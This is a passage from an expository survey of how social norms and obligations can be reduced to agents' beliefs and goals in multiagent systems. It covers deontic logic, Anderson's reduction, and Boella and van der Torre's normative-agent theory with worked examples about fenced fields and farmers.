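# Reducing Social Norms and Obligations to Agents' Beliefs and Goals

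## Norms, beliefs and goals, and what it means to reduce one to the other

A norm is a rule of a group or institution about what its members must, may or must not do. Norms do much to keep people from interfering with one another, and researchers on multiagent systems (collections of programs or robots, called agents, that act on their own and interact) want artificial agents to handle them too. One proposal is to restate norms, laws and obligations in terms of agents' beliefs and goals. An agent would then comply with a norm for the same kind of reason that it does anything else, and its designer would not need to build a separate mechanism for obligations.

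If a city requires delivery robots on the pavement to wait at red lights as pedestrians do, an engineer can write the rule into the control program, so that the command to cross is unavailable while the light is red. Alternatively, the engineer can leave the command available and give the robot reasons to wait by telling it that the rule exists, that the city fines the owners of robots that break it, and that drivers expect pedestrians to stand still. The first robot never breaks the rule, even when the light is stuck on red or it should cross to make room for an ambulance at the kerb. The second robot can cross in those cases, but it may also cross one day because the fine is small.

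The rule is the norm, and an obligation is what the rule requires of a particular robot at a particular crossing while the lamp is red. People often don't distinguish the two in everyday speech, but thousands of obligations begin and end under the city's one rule.

### Why build an agent that can break a rule

Many researchers start from the definition proposed in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006), which *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) repeats almost unchanged. A normative multiagent system is a multiagent system together with one or more normative systems, each consisting of a body of norms and the arrangements for applying and changing them. The agents "can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms", and the normative systems specify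 how, and how far, the agents may modify those norms. The robot without the command does not meet this definition, because it decides nothing and its program does not represent the rule.

In 2001, Jones and Carmo defined a normative system as sets of agents whose interactions are norm-governed, and they allowed for actual behaviour to fall short of the ideal. Boella and colleagues disagreed with parts of this definition when they wrote their own in 2006. They still allowed for violations, but they no longer counted the agents as part of the normative system, and they added the agents' control over the norms.

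The case for violable norms is largely practical. Meyer and Wieringa, whom Boella and colleagues quote, complained in 1993 that people who specify computer systems often just rule out illegal behaviour, and so never specify what should happen when it occurs anyway. It will occur in a system that strangers' programs can join. Somebody then has to detect the violation and perhaps impose a sanction, meaning a penalty given to an agent because of a violation. Neither is possible if the system cannot represent violations. Boella and colleagues therefore treat norms as soft constraints rather than hard ones.

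They raise two further objections to writing norms as constraints fitted to one application. Constraints remove options, so it is unclear how to express a permission, such as permission to use a file, which removes none. It is also unclear how norms written this way could evolve. Their underlying worry is that central control would make a system of agents orderly but severely reduce the autonomy that makes them agents.

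The waiting rule is a regulative norm, meaning one that obliges, forbids or permits. Constitutive norms have the form "X counts as Y in context C". A fenced field counts as property, and in the imaginary city a robot below a certain weight counts as a pedestrian when it is on the pavement. Without this constitutive norm, the waiting rule would not apply to the robot. A theory that restates norms as attitudes has to deal with both kinds. A goal is the obvious candidate for restating a duty to wait, but a belief looks closer for "counts as a pedestrian".

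Boella and colleagues note that their definition makes "no presumptions about the internal workings of an agent". It doesn't specify which attitudes an agent must have, so an agent could satisfy it by treating norms as goals, as threats, or as something else.

### Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

The usual design for an agent that acts on reasons is the BDI agent, which is built from beliefs, desires and intentions. It derives from the theory of human practical reasoning that the philosopher Michael Bratman set out in the 1980s. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes the three attitudes as the informational, motivational and deliberative sides of agency.

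A belief is something the agent takes to be true, such as that the lamp is red or that the rule is in force. A desire is something it wants, and desires may conflict or be unachievable. The robot may want to deliver by noon, avoid fines and save its battery, even if it cannot do all three. A goal is a state the agent has chosen to pursue, and most models require an agent's goals to be consistent with one another. An intention is a goal or plan that the agent has committed to carrying out. On Bratman's account, the intention directly causes the action, while beliefs and desires contribute by leading to the intention. Rao and colleagues later turned the theory into a practical design for software. Zuppiroli and colleagues describe the agents in this design as holding only simple beliefs about the current state of the world, with no "or" or "if", and treating plans as a special sort of belief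 about how to reach future states.

None of these parts is a duty, so a designer who wants the robot to respond to the red-light rule must either represent the rule using beliefs and goals or add a component. One reason to hesitate over the first option is a distinction made by the sociologist Göran Therborn. In a classification that Boella and colleagues report, he separated normative action, which comes from wanting to do the right thing, from action that aims at some end and action that expresses an emotion. A robot that waits in order to save its owner a fine is clearly pursuing an end. If "comply with the rule" is itself one of the robot's goals, it is much harder to tell whether the robot is acting normatively or pursuing an end.

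### The logic that a reduction has to recover

Logicians had worked out a theory of obligation well before anybody wanted to put one into a robot. Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, and its modern form dates from the work of Georg Henrik von Wright in 1951. The benchmark system is standard deontic logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents as a tidied version of von Wright's. It adds to ordinary propositional logic one operator, O, so that Op means "it is obligatory that p". Permission is then the absence of an obligation to the contrary (Pp is short for ¬O¬p), and a prohibition of p is simply O¬p. Two axioms govern the operator:

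K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)

D: Op → ¬O¬p

Axiom K implies that if it ought to be that the robot signals if it turns, and it ought to be that the robot turns, then it ought to be that it signals. Axiom D rules out conflicts, so nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. A further rule makes every theorem of the logic obligatory. Few logicians defend this rule for its own sake, but logicians accept it because it places the system in a well-studied family of logics.

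The meaning of O comes from possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. Each world has a set of worlds that are acceptable by its standards, and Op is true at a world when p holds in every member of that set. The set is never empty, which makes D valid. If p and ¬p were both obligatory, some acceptable world would have to contain both. Many writers say "ideal" instead of "acceptable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Deontic Logic* warn that this choice "is not innocent". An ideal world might be one in which people do more than duty requires. The actual world need not be among the acceptable ones, so p does not follow from Op, and the logic remains consistent even if robots cross on red.

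However, Pigozzi and van der Torre point out that standard deontic logic represents obligations and permissions but never the norms they come from. It can express the robot's obligation to wait, for example, but not the city's rule that creates the obligation. This is a serious omission for agent systems whose definition requires explicitly represented norms.

### Anderson's reduction and Kanger's

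In 1956 the American logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed, in a technical report for the Office of Naval Research, that the obligation operator O need not be a basic notion. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger proposed an equivalent idea in a pamphlet he distributed privately in 1957. Hilpinen and McNamara, in their historical survey of deontic logic, find an early form of the idea in Leibniz, who defined the obligatory as what is necessary for being a good person.

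Anderson's version needs the ordinary logic of necessity (□, "necessarily") and possibility (◇, "possibly"), and one new constant, V, which stands for "a violation has occurred". The definition and the one assumption about V are:

Op = □(¬p → V)

◇¬V

The robot has an obligation to wait if, necessarily, its not waiting means that a violation (V) has occurred. This assumes that a world without violations is possible. The robot has permission to do p if ◇(p ∧ ¬V), meaning that it could do p without any violation occurring.

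The axioms of standard deontic logic now become theorems. For D, suppose p and ¬p were both obligatory. Then V would follow necessarily from ¬p, and also from p. Since one of the two is always true, V would be necessary, which the assumption rules out. For K, if p → q and p are both obligatory, both hold in every possible world without violations, so q does too and is therefore obligatory. With the weakest standard logic of necessity, Anderson's definition yields every theorem of standard deontic logic and no other theorems in that logic's vocabulary.

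Kanger's version is the mirror image. It uses a constant d, for "all normative demands are met", with the assumption ◇d and the definition

Op = □(d → p)

Read d as ¬V, and each definition turns into the other by contraposition.

The reduction also has theorems that standard deontic logic cannot state, because they mix obligation with necessity. One is Op → ◇p, a version of "ought implies can". If p were impossible, an obligation to bring about p would make violation unavoidable, contrary to the assumption that violation can be avoided. Routley and Plumwood raised doubts about the principle, and Standefer argues that those doubts are misguided in relevant logics, which require a real connection between the "if" and the "then" of a conditional. A less welcome theorem is □p → Op, which makes every necessary truth obligatory, including the truths of arithmetic. In 1967 Anderson tried another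 definition, which drops the box and uses relevant implication for the arrow. Lokhorst (2008) sets it out in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*. Under this definition, a truth of logic is no longer obligatory merely because it is a truth of logic.

Anderson and Kanger had real necessity in mind, the sort for which whatever is necessary is also true. Adding that principle yields a further theorem, O(Op → p), which says that it ought to be that obligations are fulfilled. In any possible world without a violation, if p is obligatory, then ¬p → V holds and V is false, so p is true. Standard deontic logic does not have this theorem. Anyone who accepts the reduction on its intended reading should therefore think the standard system too weak, as Hilpinen and McNamara also conclude.

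### What V leaves unexplained

Anderson's proofs require only that V be false in some possible world, which does little to explain what a violation is.

Anderson originally defined an obligatory action as one whose omission entails the application of some unspecified penalty, as Timothy Smiley reports in *Relative necessity* (1963). Taken literally, this definition fails. If a robot could cross on red at three in the morning and escape the fine, then crossing does not necessarily bring the fine, and by the definition the robot had no obligation to wait. Defining obligation by liability to a fine works better, since an unseen offender is still liable. But "liable" may just mean that the city is permitted to fine the owner, in which case the definition still relies on a deontic notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry and finds a plainer circularity in Kanger's version,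 because "all normative demands are met" already contains the idea of a demand.

Lokhorst (2006), in *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, proved the suspicion formally. He lists proposed readings of the positive constant, Kanger's d, among them "the good thing", "the law" and "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose", and remarks that most of them "sound like poetry rather than logic". He then adds quantifiers over propositions, so that the language can express "every p such that". In most of the systems in this family, d is then provably equivalent to "everything obligatory is the case". To see why, suppose d is true, and take any obligatory p. By definition d necessarily implies p, so p is true. Conversely, suppose everything obligatory is true. Since d necessarily implies itself, d is obligatory, and so d is true. It follows that V is equivalent to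 "some obligation is unfulfilled".

Lokhorst also did the construction in reverse. He took O as basic, defined the constant as "all obligations are fulfilled" and, in sufficiently strong systems, derived Anderson's equation as a theorem. The formal result therefore gives no reason to think that violation is more basic than obligation, and anyone who wants to explain obligation in terms of violation needs some other reason for doing so.

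The box, read as "necessarily", must range only over situations in which the city has its actual norms, because it is physically possible for a robot to cross on red without a violation if the city has repealed the rule. Norms therefore enter the definition through the box as well as through V, and a full reduction would have to account for both.

### Three claims that go by the name of reduction

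Anderson defined obligation without mentioning anyone's mind. Proposals to reduce norms to beliefs and goals go further, but they differ in what they claim. There are at least three such claims, and a person can consistently accept any one of them and reject the others.

The definitional claim is that an obligation consists in somebody's attitudes. The robot's obligation to wait, for example, consists in certain agents, not necessarily including the robot, believing, wanting or expecting certain things. Boella and colleagues cite the sociologist Jack Gibbs, who observed in 1965 that norms variously involve a collective evaluation of what behaviour ought to be, a collective expectation of what it will be, and reactions such as sanctions, so there are many candidates for what an obligation consists in. An obligation without the attitudes, or the attitudes without an obligation, would refute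 such a definition.

According to the causal claim, recognising an obligation causes an agent to form a goal. This describes how agents work but leaves open what an obligation is. The natural way to test the claim is to observe whether some agents recognise a norm without forming such a goal, or comply without recognising any norm.

The translation claim, which is the most modest, is that an engineer can express a norm in a form that a program can use, such as a constraint, a cost or a mapping into an existing agent language, and get suitable behaviour. Alberti and colleagues, whose paper Boella and colleagues introduce, map obligations, prohibitions and permissions to "expectations" in a framework for open societies of agents, and support the mapping by showing that the two have similar semantics. One can find this mapping useful without believing that obligations *are* expectations. A translation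 fails when it loses a distinction that matters, for instance if a program represents a fine as a cost and cannot distinguish paying it from complying with the norm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related point that Anderson and Kanger's reduction is formally useful whether or not it is an analysis of obligation, but that its philosophical significance depends on whether it is one.

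The main positions on norms in agents differ in which of these claims they accept. Engineers who turn norms into constraints, costs and plans need only the translation claim. Theories on which an agent first believes that a norm is in force and then adopts a goal because of that belief include the causal claim, but can treat the norm itself as something outside the agent. In 2002, Broersen and colleagues gave obligations their own component alongside beliefs, intentions and desires. They agree that obligations help generate goals but deny that obligations are a kind of desire. Those who regard norms as public facts that anyone can consult, whatever a particular agent thinks, reject the definitional claim, at least for private attitudes.

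Two positions accept the definitional claim, and each puts mental attitudes where Anderson had V. The first builds norms out of what the members of a group expect, prefer and accept. Emiliano Lorini, as Pigozzi and van der Torre summarise his work, starts from norms "grounded on agents' collective attitudes" and then studies how those norms affect individual decisions, which combines the definitional claim with the causal one. The second position treats the normative system, the city with its traffic rules and fines, as an agent in its own right, so the robot's obligation to wait is a goal of the city's.

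## Obligations as the goals of a normative system treated as an agent

In a series of papers from 2003 on, the computer scientists Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre developed the view that the robot's obligation to wait is a goal of the city. Their reduction is the most thorough. They define obligations, permissions and constitutive norms in terms of beliefs, desires and goals, nearly all of which belong to one agent, the normative system.

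The idea of treating a normative system as an agent grew out of a problem about sanctions. *Policy Management for Virtual Communities of Agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2003) recounts that Boella and Lesmo argued in 2002 that norms are useless without sanctions, and that a designer can't assume that violations automatically lead to sanctions. A robot that crosses on red is fined only if somebody decides to fine it. If a sanction is an action, some agent must perform it, and Boella and Lesmo assigned that role to the normative system. Boella and van der Torre kept this arrangement, supplied a logic for it, and called a normative system treated this way the normative agent.

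### Why describe a city as an agent

Boella and van der Torre talk about a city as if it had a mind, though they do not suppose that it does. Their case for doing so starts from delegation. *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* (2006) adopts Cristiano Castelfranchi's notion of a social order, a pattern of interaction that lets some agents satisfy their interests even though the agents interfere with one another. Pedestrians, drivers and the owners of delivery robots all want to avoid accidents, but none of them can ensure this alone. The city has the goal that robots wait at red lights in the sense that all or some of these agents have delegated that goal to it. Because a delegated goal needs continuous work, the agents also attribute to the city the ability to enforce conformity and two subgoals, which are to treat nonconforming behaviour as a violation and to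 punish it.

A separate argument starts from how people predict one another's behavior. They attribute beliefs and goals to each other, an ability that psychologists call theory of mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance, and people also apply it to cats and stuck screws. Boella and van der Torre (2005), in *From the Theory of Mind to the Construction of Social Reality*, suggest that people understand institutions in the same way. Nobody has direct bodily experience of a normative system, so people think of it as an agent, which is more familiar, much as they talk about time in terms of space. This is a plausible psychological hypothesis, but the paper has no experiment to support it. The engineering argument does not depend on that hypothesis. An artificial agent that can already model other agents needs no further machinery to reason about norms,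 because it can model the authority as another agent.

Both authors accept that the analogy is incomplete. A normative agent can act only through its members and representatives, such as police officers, and it exists only because others attribute attitudes to it. Their formal model separates real agents from socially constructed ones, and a constructed agent, such as the city, must appear in at least one real agent's view of the world.

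Boella and van der Torre hold that the normative agent's attitudes are public because the whole community collectively attributes them to it. This is their reply to the worry that norms become private if they are treated as somebody's goals. An agent's real goals are usually hidden, and others can only infer them from behaviour, whereas a norm that nobody could discover would produce no order. On their account, a driver can look up the city's goals, though not those of the driver in front. But if she is thinking of running a red light, she needs to know how the city's officials will behave tonight, and she can't look that up.

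### Conditional rules and input/output logic

Most desires and goals come with conditions attached, so Boella and van der Torre write every attitude as a rule. The rule

fenced → ¬trespass

has a condition on the left and a consequence on the right. If it is one of an agent's goals, then the agent has the goal that nobody trespasses whenever the field has a fence. The same notation serves for beliefs and desires. A rule that applies always has ⊤ on the left.

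What follows from a set of such rules depends on the logic. They use a simplified form of input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000. The input describes a situation, and the output is whatever the rules tell the agent to believe or want in that situation. New rules come from old ones by two principles:

Strengthening of the input: from p → r, infer p ∧ q → r.

Cumulative transitivity: from p → q and p ∧ q → r, infer p → r.

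Suppose a city believes "light robot → pedestrian" and "pedestrian → road user". Strengthening the second belief gives "light robot and pedestrian → road user". Cumulative transitivity combines this with the first belief to give "light robot → road user".

Unlike most logics, this one has no identity rule, p → p. If the rule applied to goals, the normative agent would want a walker to have entered a field as soon as the walker had entered it. Boella and van der Torre omitted the rule for beliefs for a different reason. It held in a 2004 version of their theory, so a fence counted as a fence. They came to think this wrong, because "counts as" should map a physical fact to a legal category, and a fence is not a legal category.

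Priorities between rules allow for exceptions, even though strengthening of the input makes a rule about fenced fields also cover fenced fields by rivers, on Sundays and during floods. When the rules that apply in a situation clash, the reasoner looks for the largest sets of rules whose output contradicts neither itself nor the input, and keeps whichever set ranks highest in the agent's order of priority. If several sets tie, a sceptical reasoner accepts only what all of them yield, and a credulous one accepts what any of them yields. Agents may rank their rules differently, but goals always outrank desires, a stipulation that the definition of obligation depends on.

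### Six conditions for an obligation

Let a be an ordinary agent, n the normative agent, x something that a could see to, and s a sanction. Write ∼x for the opposite of x, and V(∼x) for n's recognising ∼x as a violation by a. According to Boella and van der Torre, a has an obligation to see to it that x, with sanction s, in the context Y, exactly when these six conditions hold:

1. Given Y, n desires x and has it as a goal, and n has assigned this goal to a.
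2. Given Y and ∼x, n desires V(∼x) and has it as a goal.
3. In every situation, n desires ¬V(∼x).
4. Given Y and V(∼x), n desires s and has it as a goal.
5. Given Y, n desires ∼s.
6. Given Y, a desires ∼s.

Condition 1 is central to the definition and is summed up as "your wish is my command". *Normative Multiagent Systems and Trust Dynamics* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) gives the same equation from the other side: the wishes of the normative system are the commands of the agent. The assignment to a is needed because a city wants many things that are not a given robot's responsibility. It may want clean streets without having assigned a delivery robot to sweep them.

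Condition 2 adapts Anderson's link between obligation and violation. For Anderson, the violation followed necessarily from the forbidden behaviour. Here V(∼x) is a decision that n makes, and only n's motivation to make it connects it to that behaviour. A robot can therefore cross on red without any official recognising a violation, and the obligation still holds.

Conditions 3 and 5 keep n from recognising violations and imposing sanctions indiscriminately. If the city fined robots whether they waited or not, a robot would gain nothing by waiting, and the norm would have no effect. Condition 3 requires n to desire that there be no violations, which is stronger than requiring only that n not desire them. Both conditions use desires rather than goals because n ranks its goals above its desires. After a robot has crossed, n's goal of recognising the violation conflicts with its desire that there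 be none, and the goal takes priority. As long as the robot waits, the goal does not apply, so n follows the desire.

Condition 4 ties the sanction to n's recognition of a violation rather than directly to the forbidden act, so an official can call something a violation and then let the offender off. Boella and van der Torre compare conditions 2 and 4 to what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called instrumental norms, because both conditions contribute to the norm's main goal.

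Condition 6 is the only one that concerns a's own mind. Oddly, it implies that if the sanction is a fine, an owner too rich to mind fines has no obligation of this kind, whatever the city wants. But the definition in the 2003 paper also covers obligations without sanctions, for which the first three conditions suffice, so the rich owner can still have an obligation of this simpler kind.

That paper also differs by prefixing the conditions with "agent a believes that", so it defines when an agent believes that it has an obligation. The 2006 version drops the prefix and states what the normative agent's attitudes are, assuming that everybody can know them. Neither version represents the norm as a separate object; both use a cluster of goals and desires instead. Pigozzi and van der Torre criticize standard deontic logic for leaving out the norms themselves, and their criticism may therefore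 apply to this theory too.

### The fenced field

The worked example in the 2006 paper is a society with a rule against entering fenced fields. A walker, a, would like to enter one (⊤ → trespass) and would also like to avoid the sanction (⊤ → ¬s), and the second desire is the stronger. The normative agent has five rules. With the walker's dislike of the sanction, they line up with the six conditions like this, where V is short for V(trespass):

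| Condition | Rule | Whose attitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep out | fenced → ¬trespass | n's goal and desire, assigned to a |
| 2. Recognise entry as a violation | fenced ∧ trespass → V | n's goal and desire |
| 3. No violations | ⊤ → ¬V | n's desire |
| 4. Punish violations | fenced ∧ V → s | n's goal and desire |
| 5. No needless punishment | fenced → ¬s | n's desire |
| 6. The sanction is unwelcome | ⊤ → ¬s | a's desire |

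Conditions 1, 3 and 5 hold by inspection. Condition 6 follows by strengthening of the input, because the walker dislikes the sanction in every situation and therefore dislikes it when the field has a fence.

Conditions 2 and 4 depend on the priorities. If the walker is inside a fenced field, the recognition rule yields V and the general desire for no violations yields ¬V. No consistent set can contain both rules, and the set with the goal takes priority over the set with the desire, so the result is V. If n has recognised the violation, the punishment rule yields s and the desire to avoid needless punishment yields ¬s, and the goal again takes priority. All six conditions hold, so the walker has an obligation not to trespass, with sanction s, when the field has a fence.

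Next the society wants to let people into fields beside a river. Instead of equating permission with the absence of a contrary obligation, Boella and van der Torre define it as a goal: a has permission to do x in context Y when n has the goal that, given Y and x, x does not count as a violation. For the river, they add the goal

fenced ∧ river ∧ trespass → ¬V

and rank it above the goal of recognising trespass. A walker who enters a riverside field now triggers both goals, and the permission wins. Since n does not recognise a violation, the punishment rule has nothing to act on, and n's desire not to punish stands. Condition 2 fails in this context, so the walker has no obligation to keep out.

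Permissions defined this way have their own content, which answers the objection that constraints can only take options away. On this account, which follows legal scholars, the main role of a permission is to create an exception. For example, a permission to use a file with authorisation makes sense only against a general ban on using it. However, the definition grants no permission where nobody has thought to forbid anything. If n has no goals about open moorland, a walker there has neither an obligation to keep off nor, in this sense, permission to walk.

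### When a fence counts as property

The city's rule that a light robot counts as a pedestrian is difficult for any theory that restates norms as goals. Boella and van der Torre restate it as a belief. The 2004 paper *Attributing mental attitudes to social entities* is subtitled "Constitutive rules are beliefs, regulative rules are goals".

The philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, such as the presence of a fence, from institutional facts, such as ownership, which exist only through constitutive rules. In the formal definition, x counts as y in context C for the normative agent n exactly when n's beliefs yield y from C together with x. The consequence y must be an institutional fact, which belongs only to n's beliefs and has no direct counterpart in the world. So "if it has a fence, it is property" cannot be false of a field in the way that "if a glass drops, it breaks" can be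 false of a particular glass.

With that belief in place, the society can rewrite its goals. The belief is

fenced → property

and in n's rules "property" takes the place of "fenced" throughout, so that the central goal becomes property → ¬trespass. Working out what n wants now takes two steps. First the beliefs turn brute facts into institutional ones. Then the goals and desires operate on the institutional facts and the brute facts together. The brute facts have to go back in at this point because, without an identity rule, the beliefs yield only "property" and lose both the fence and the walker. For a walker in a fenced field, the result is the same as before: the field is property, the entry is a violation, and n has the goal of punishing it.

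The river exception becomes a matter of classification too. A belief that ranks above the original one,

fenced ∧ river → ¬property

removes riverside fields from the category. This differs from saying that a riverside field is property that anyone may enter, which would take a permission.

The extra layer adds rules, but it makes the law easier to change. To make inherited fields property as well, the system needs only one new belief (inherited → property), and every rule about property then applies to them. Boella and van der Torre liken this to data abstraction in programming, where a programmer can change how a data type works inside without changing the programs that use it. They advise a designer to weigh how many regulative norms share the same conditions, and how often those conditions change, against the burden of the additional rules. They also use the layering to explain Searle's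 puzzling remark that constitutive rules regulate as well as constitute. An agent's goals depend on its beliefs, so a change in what counts as property changes which goals apply.

They call two normative systems equivalent if the same violations hold in the same state of the world. The fence rules and the property rules are equivalent in this sense. They also sketch a proof of a stronger claim, that the two systems agree in everything they yield, but the sketch contains a mistake. It says that the property rules yield both ¬trespass and ¬s for a walker in a riverside field. But the rules that would yield these apply only to property, and the field by the river is not property, so only the general desire for no violations remains.

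The two sets of rules differ in two ways, and the second is more fundamental. First, nothing in the property rules makes n prefer to leave the riverside walker unpunished. The 2003 version of condition 5 easily repairs this, since it has n desire not to punish in every situation, whether or not the field is property. Second, under the fence rules, even by the river, n still has the goal that people keep out of fenced fields but does not treat entry as a violation, whereas under the property rules n has no wish about entry there at all.

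Other logicians formalise the counts-as relation differently. Jones and Sergot's influential 1996 formalisation treats it as a special conditional that holds within an institution. Gelati and colleagues object that its consequences then allow no exceptions, although a raised hand at an auction doesn't count as a bid if the person is scratching their head. Priorities between beliefs handle that case. Grossi and colleagues accept the identity rule that Boella and van der Torre reject, because they understand the relation as classification within a context, which makes it harmless that a fence counts as a fence.

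### How an agent decides whether to comply

None of the six conditions requires the walker to adopt the goal of keeping out. The walker dislikes the sanction and knows what the normative agent wants, but still has to decide whether to keep out.

Boella and van der Torre have the agent decide by recursive modelling, a method that Gmytrasiewicz and Durfee introduced for agents who need to predict each other. For each possible action, the agent works out what the normative agent would observe and believe, and what it would do in response. The agent then compares the final outcomes by its own priorities rather than by numerical utilities. A rule is unfulfilled in an outcome if its condition holds there but its consequence does not, and each agent prefers the outcome whose unfulfilled rules matter least to it.

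If the walker stays out of the fenced field, n has nothing to do and all its rules are fulfilled. If the walker goes in, n has four possible responses:

| n's response to entry | n's unfulfilled goals | n's unfulfilled desires without a matching goal |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise and punish | keep out | no violations; no needless punishment |
| Recognise, don't punish | keep out; punish violations | no violations |
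| Punish, don't recognise | keep out; recognise entry | no needless punishment |
| Neither | keep out; recognise entry | none |

The goal that people keep out can no longer be fulfilled in any row. Since n fulfils all its other goals only in the first row, and goals outrank desires, the walker should expect the response in that row.

Boella and van der Torre call an agent selfish if it considers only its own unfulfilled desires and goals. The selfish walker stays out because its desire to avoid the sanction, which entering would leave unfulfilled, is stronger than its desire to enter. Their 2003 paper includes a calculation of the same form, in which an agent must take an action it dislikes to bring about what the authority wants. The agent has no goals of its own, and complies only because it dislikes the sanction more than the action. If it disliked the action more, it would accept the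 punishment instead. It would still have the obligation, because condition 6 requires the agent only to dislike the sanction, not to dislike it more than anything else.

A respectful agent always tries to fulfil the goals of the normative system n. It compares outcomes first by which of n's rules they leave unfulfilled, and only then by which of its own. Staying out leaves none of n's rules unfulfilled and going in leaves at least one, so the respectful walker stays out, however much it would like to go in and however small the fine. The 2005 paper on theory of mind formally defines cooperative agents in this way, as agents who put their group's goals before their private ones, and mentions that similar definitions cover agents who adopt their obligations as goals.

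The fence rules and the property rules also affect respectful agents differently. Suppose a respectful walker is beside a fenced riverside field, which anybody may enter. Under the fence rules, n still has the goal that people keep out, so a walker who puts n's goals first stays on the path. Under the property rules, n has no such goal, so the walker does as it likes and goes in. The same agent thus behaves differently under two systems that count the same acts as violations. Designers can treat the two systems as interchangeable only if they expect all agents to be selfish. Boella and van der Torre do not draw this consequence, but it follows from the definitions.

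### When the agent expects no sanction

The selfish walker stays out because of what it predicts, so changing its prediction can change its decision. The simplest case is an unwatched field. In the 2003 model, each authority can observe only certain facts and assumes that the others have not changed. If it cannot observe the walker entering, it still believes that the field is empty, and its rule about recognising trespass does not apply. The selfish walker foresees this, goes in, and fulfils both of its desires. The respectful walker still stays out because it believes that entering would leave the authority's goal unfulfilled, whether or not the authority found out.

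An authority may also see the violation and decide to do nothing. The 2003 paper illustrates this with an online community that has two levels of authority. A user wants to download a file from a provider's server. The provider forbids downloads and threatens a sanction, but the community obliges the provider to give members access. The provider would rather avoid being considered a violator by the community than treat the download as a violation. The user downloads the file, the provider doesn't enforce its own rule, and the community does not object. The user wants the file more than it fears the sanction and would have downloaded it anyway, so the example explains only why the provider does nothing.

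The 2006 version has difficulty expressing the case of an authority that just can't be bothered. Goals outrank desires, so a desire to leave offenders alone never defeats the goal of recognising violations. Only a higher-ranking goal could defeat it, and a goal of not treating entry as a violation counts as a permission in the theory. So if the officials' reluctance is a settled goal of the normative agent, the walker has permission to enter. Otherwise, the reluctance has to come from what the officials can see, from what they fear from their superiors, or from the officials themselves.

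The normative agent acts only through such people, and they have desires of their own. Boella and van der Torre address this with further norms. A community can oblige a provider to oblige its users to do something. The 2003 paper reduces this to an obligation on the provider to recognise failure to do it as a violation. The paper does not simply require the provider to have the right goal, because nobody can prove that an agent has a certain goal, and the only evidence is whether it imposes sanctions. In *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems*, Boella and van der Torre (2008) use the legal term "procedural norms" for norms that motivate officials to recognise violations and apply sanctions.

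The user models the provider, who models the community, and the chain ends at an authority whom nobody supervises. That authority acts on its own priorities, which the model takes as given. If the agent at the bottom of the chain is selfish, its reason for complying depends entirely on those priorities. That reason looks much like a threat, and the formal definition doesn't settle whether it makes sense to call it an obligation.

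### Violation games and norm-creation games

The walker's deliberation is an example of a violation game, in which an agent subject to a norm plays against the normative agent to find out whether it can break the norm unpunished, or whether the violation would be worth the penalty. The walker moves first and the normative agent replies. The walker solves the game backwards, by finding the normative agent's best reply to each possible move and then choosing the move that leads to the outcome it prefers. Because the normative agent chooses its replies rather than applying fixed penalties, the game can represent several different ways of getting away with a violation, including escaping notice and relying on an authority that has other priorities.

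The game represents the agent's motives in less detail. A selfish violator breaks a norm because doing so better satisfies its own desires, which explains many violations. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) divide intentional violations into direct violation, justified exception, civil disobedience and trolling. A robot that blocks a crossing to protest against the waiting rule and one that blocks it to annoy drivers might face the same sanction and make the same move in the game.

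A violation game takes the norm as given, whereas in a norm-creation game the agents decide which norm to have, which explains how their goals come to be delegated to the normative system. *Norm Negotiation in Multiagent Systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2006) describes a "social delegation cycle" that begins with the desires of individual agents. The agents or their representatives first negotiate a social goal. They then negotiate a norm, consisting of a joint plan for reaching the goal (the obligations) and sanctions or rewards to back it. Finally, the agents accept or reject the norm.

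The paper introduces the cycle with a simpler model, borrowed from Moshe Tennenholtz, that uses ordinary numerical payoffs. In this model, a social law restricts the strategies that agents may choose. The law is useful if, under it, every agent has a strategy that guarantees at least a target payoff, and quasi-stable if no agent profits from breaking it while the other obeys.

Suppose two farmers can each either keep their sheep at home or graze them on the other's field. If both stay at home, each earns 3, and if both trespass, each earns 1. If only one trespasses, the trespasser earns 4 and the other nothing. Without a law, each does better by trespassing whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each. In the goal negotiation they agree to aim for 3. A law that both must stay at home is useful, because it guarantees 3 to anyone who keeps it as long as the other does too. It is not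 quasi-stable, because a farmer who breaks it while the other complies earns 4. A fine of 2 for trespass reduces the lone trespasser's income to 2, which is less than the 3 earned by staying at home, so the farmers can now accept the law. They have to include the sanction in the negotiation, because without it the law would fail at the last step. A rule about which side of the road to drive on would pass without a fine, because nobody gains by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right.

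Boella and van der Torre find Tennenholtz's model too coarse for their purpose. It doesn't explain how the agents arrive at the target of 3 or at that particular law, and its single target for everybody doesn't allow for an agent with the power to negotiate a better deal than the others. It also describes desires, social goals and laws in three different formal languages. Boella and van der Torre replace it with a model that uses the same conditional rules as the rest of their theory. In this model, the agents take turns proposing social goals and responding to proposals, and a permissible proposal is a merger of the individual agents' desires.

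The agents accept a norm if it is both stable and effective. A norm is stable if the agents will act according to it, which they can work out by playing the violation game in advance. It is effective if fulfilling it achieves the desires with which the cycle began. A norm can have only one of these properties. If the farmers wanted to save their grass but rabbits had been eating most of it, a heavy fine for trespass might keep every sheep at home, but the norm would be stable without being effective, and neither farmer would have a reason to accept it.

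## Norms that become goals through an agent's belief that they are in force

Suppose a third farmer moves to the valley after her neighbours have agreed on their law against trespass. She took no part in the negotiation and may not know that there is a law. She sees that the others keep their sheep at home, and one of them tells her to do the same. She has to work out whether this is a law, a local habit or just one neighbour's demand. Boella and van der Torre assume that everybody can know what the normative system wants, so their theory does little to explain how she works this out. The cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, who were working together on norms in Rome by the early 1990s, start from her problem.

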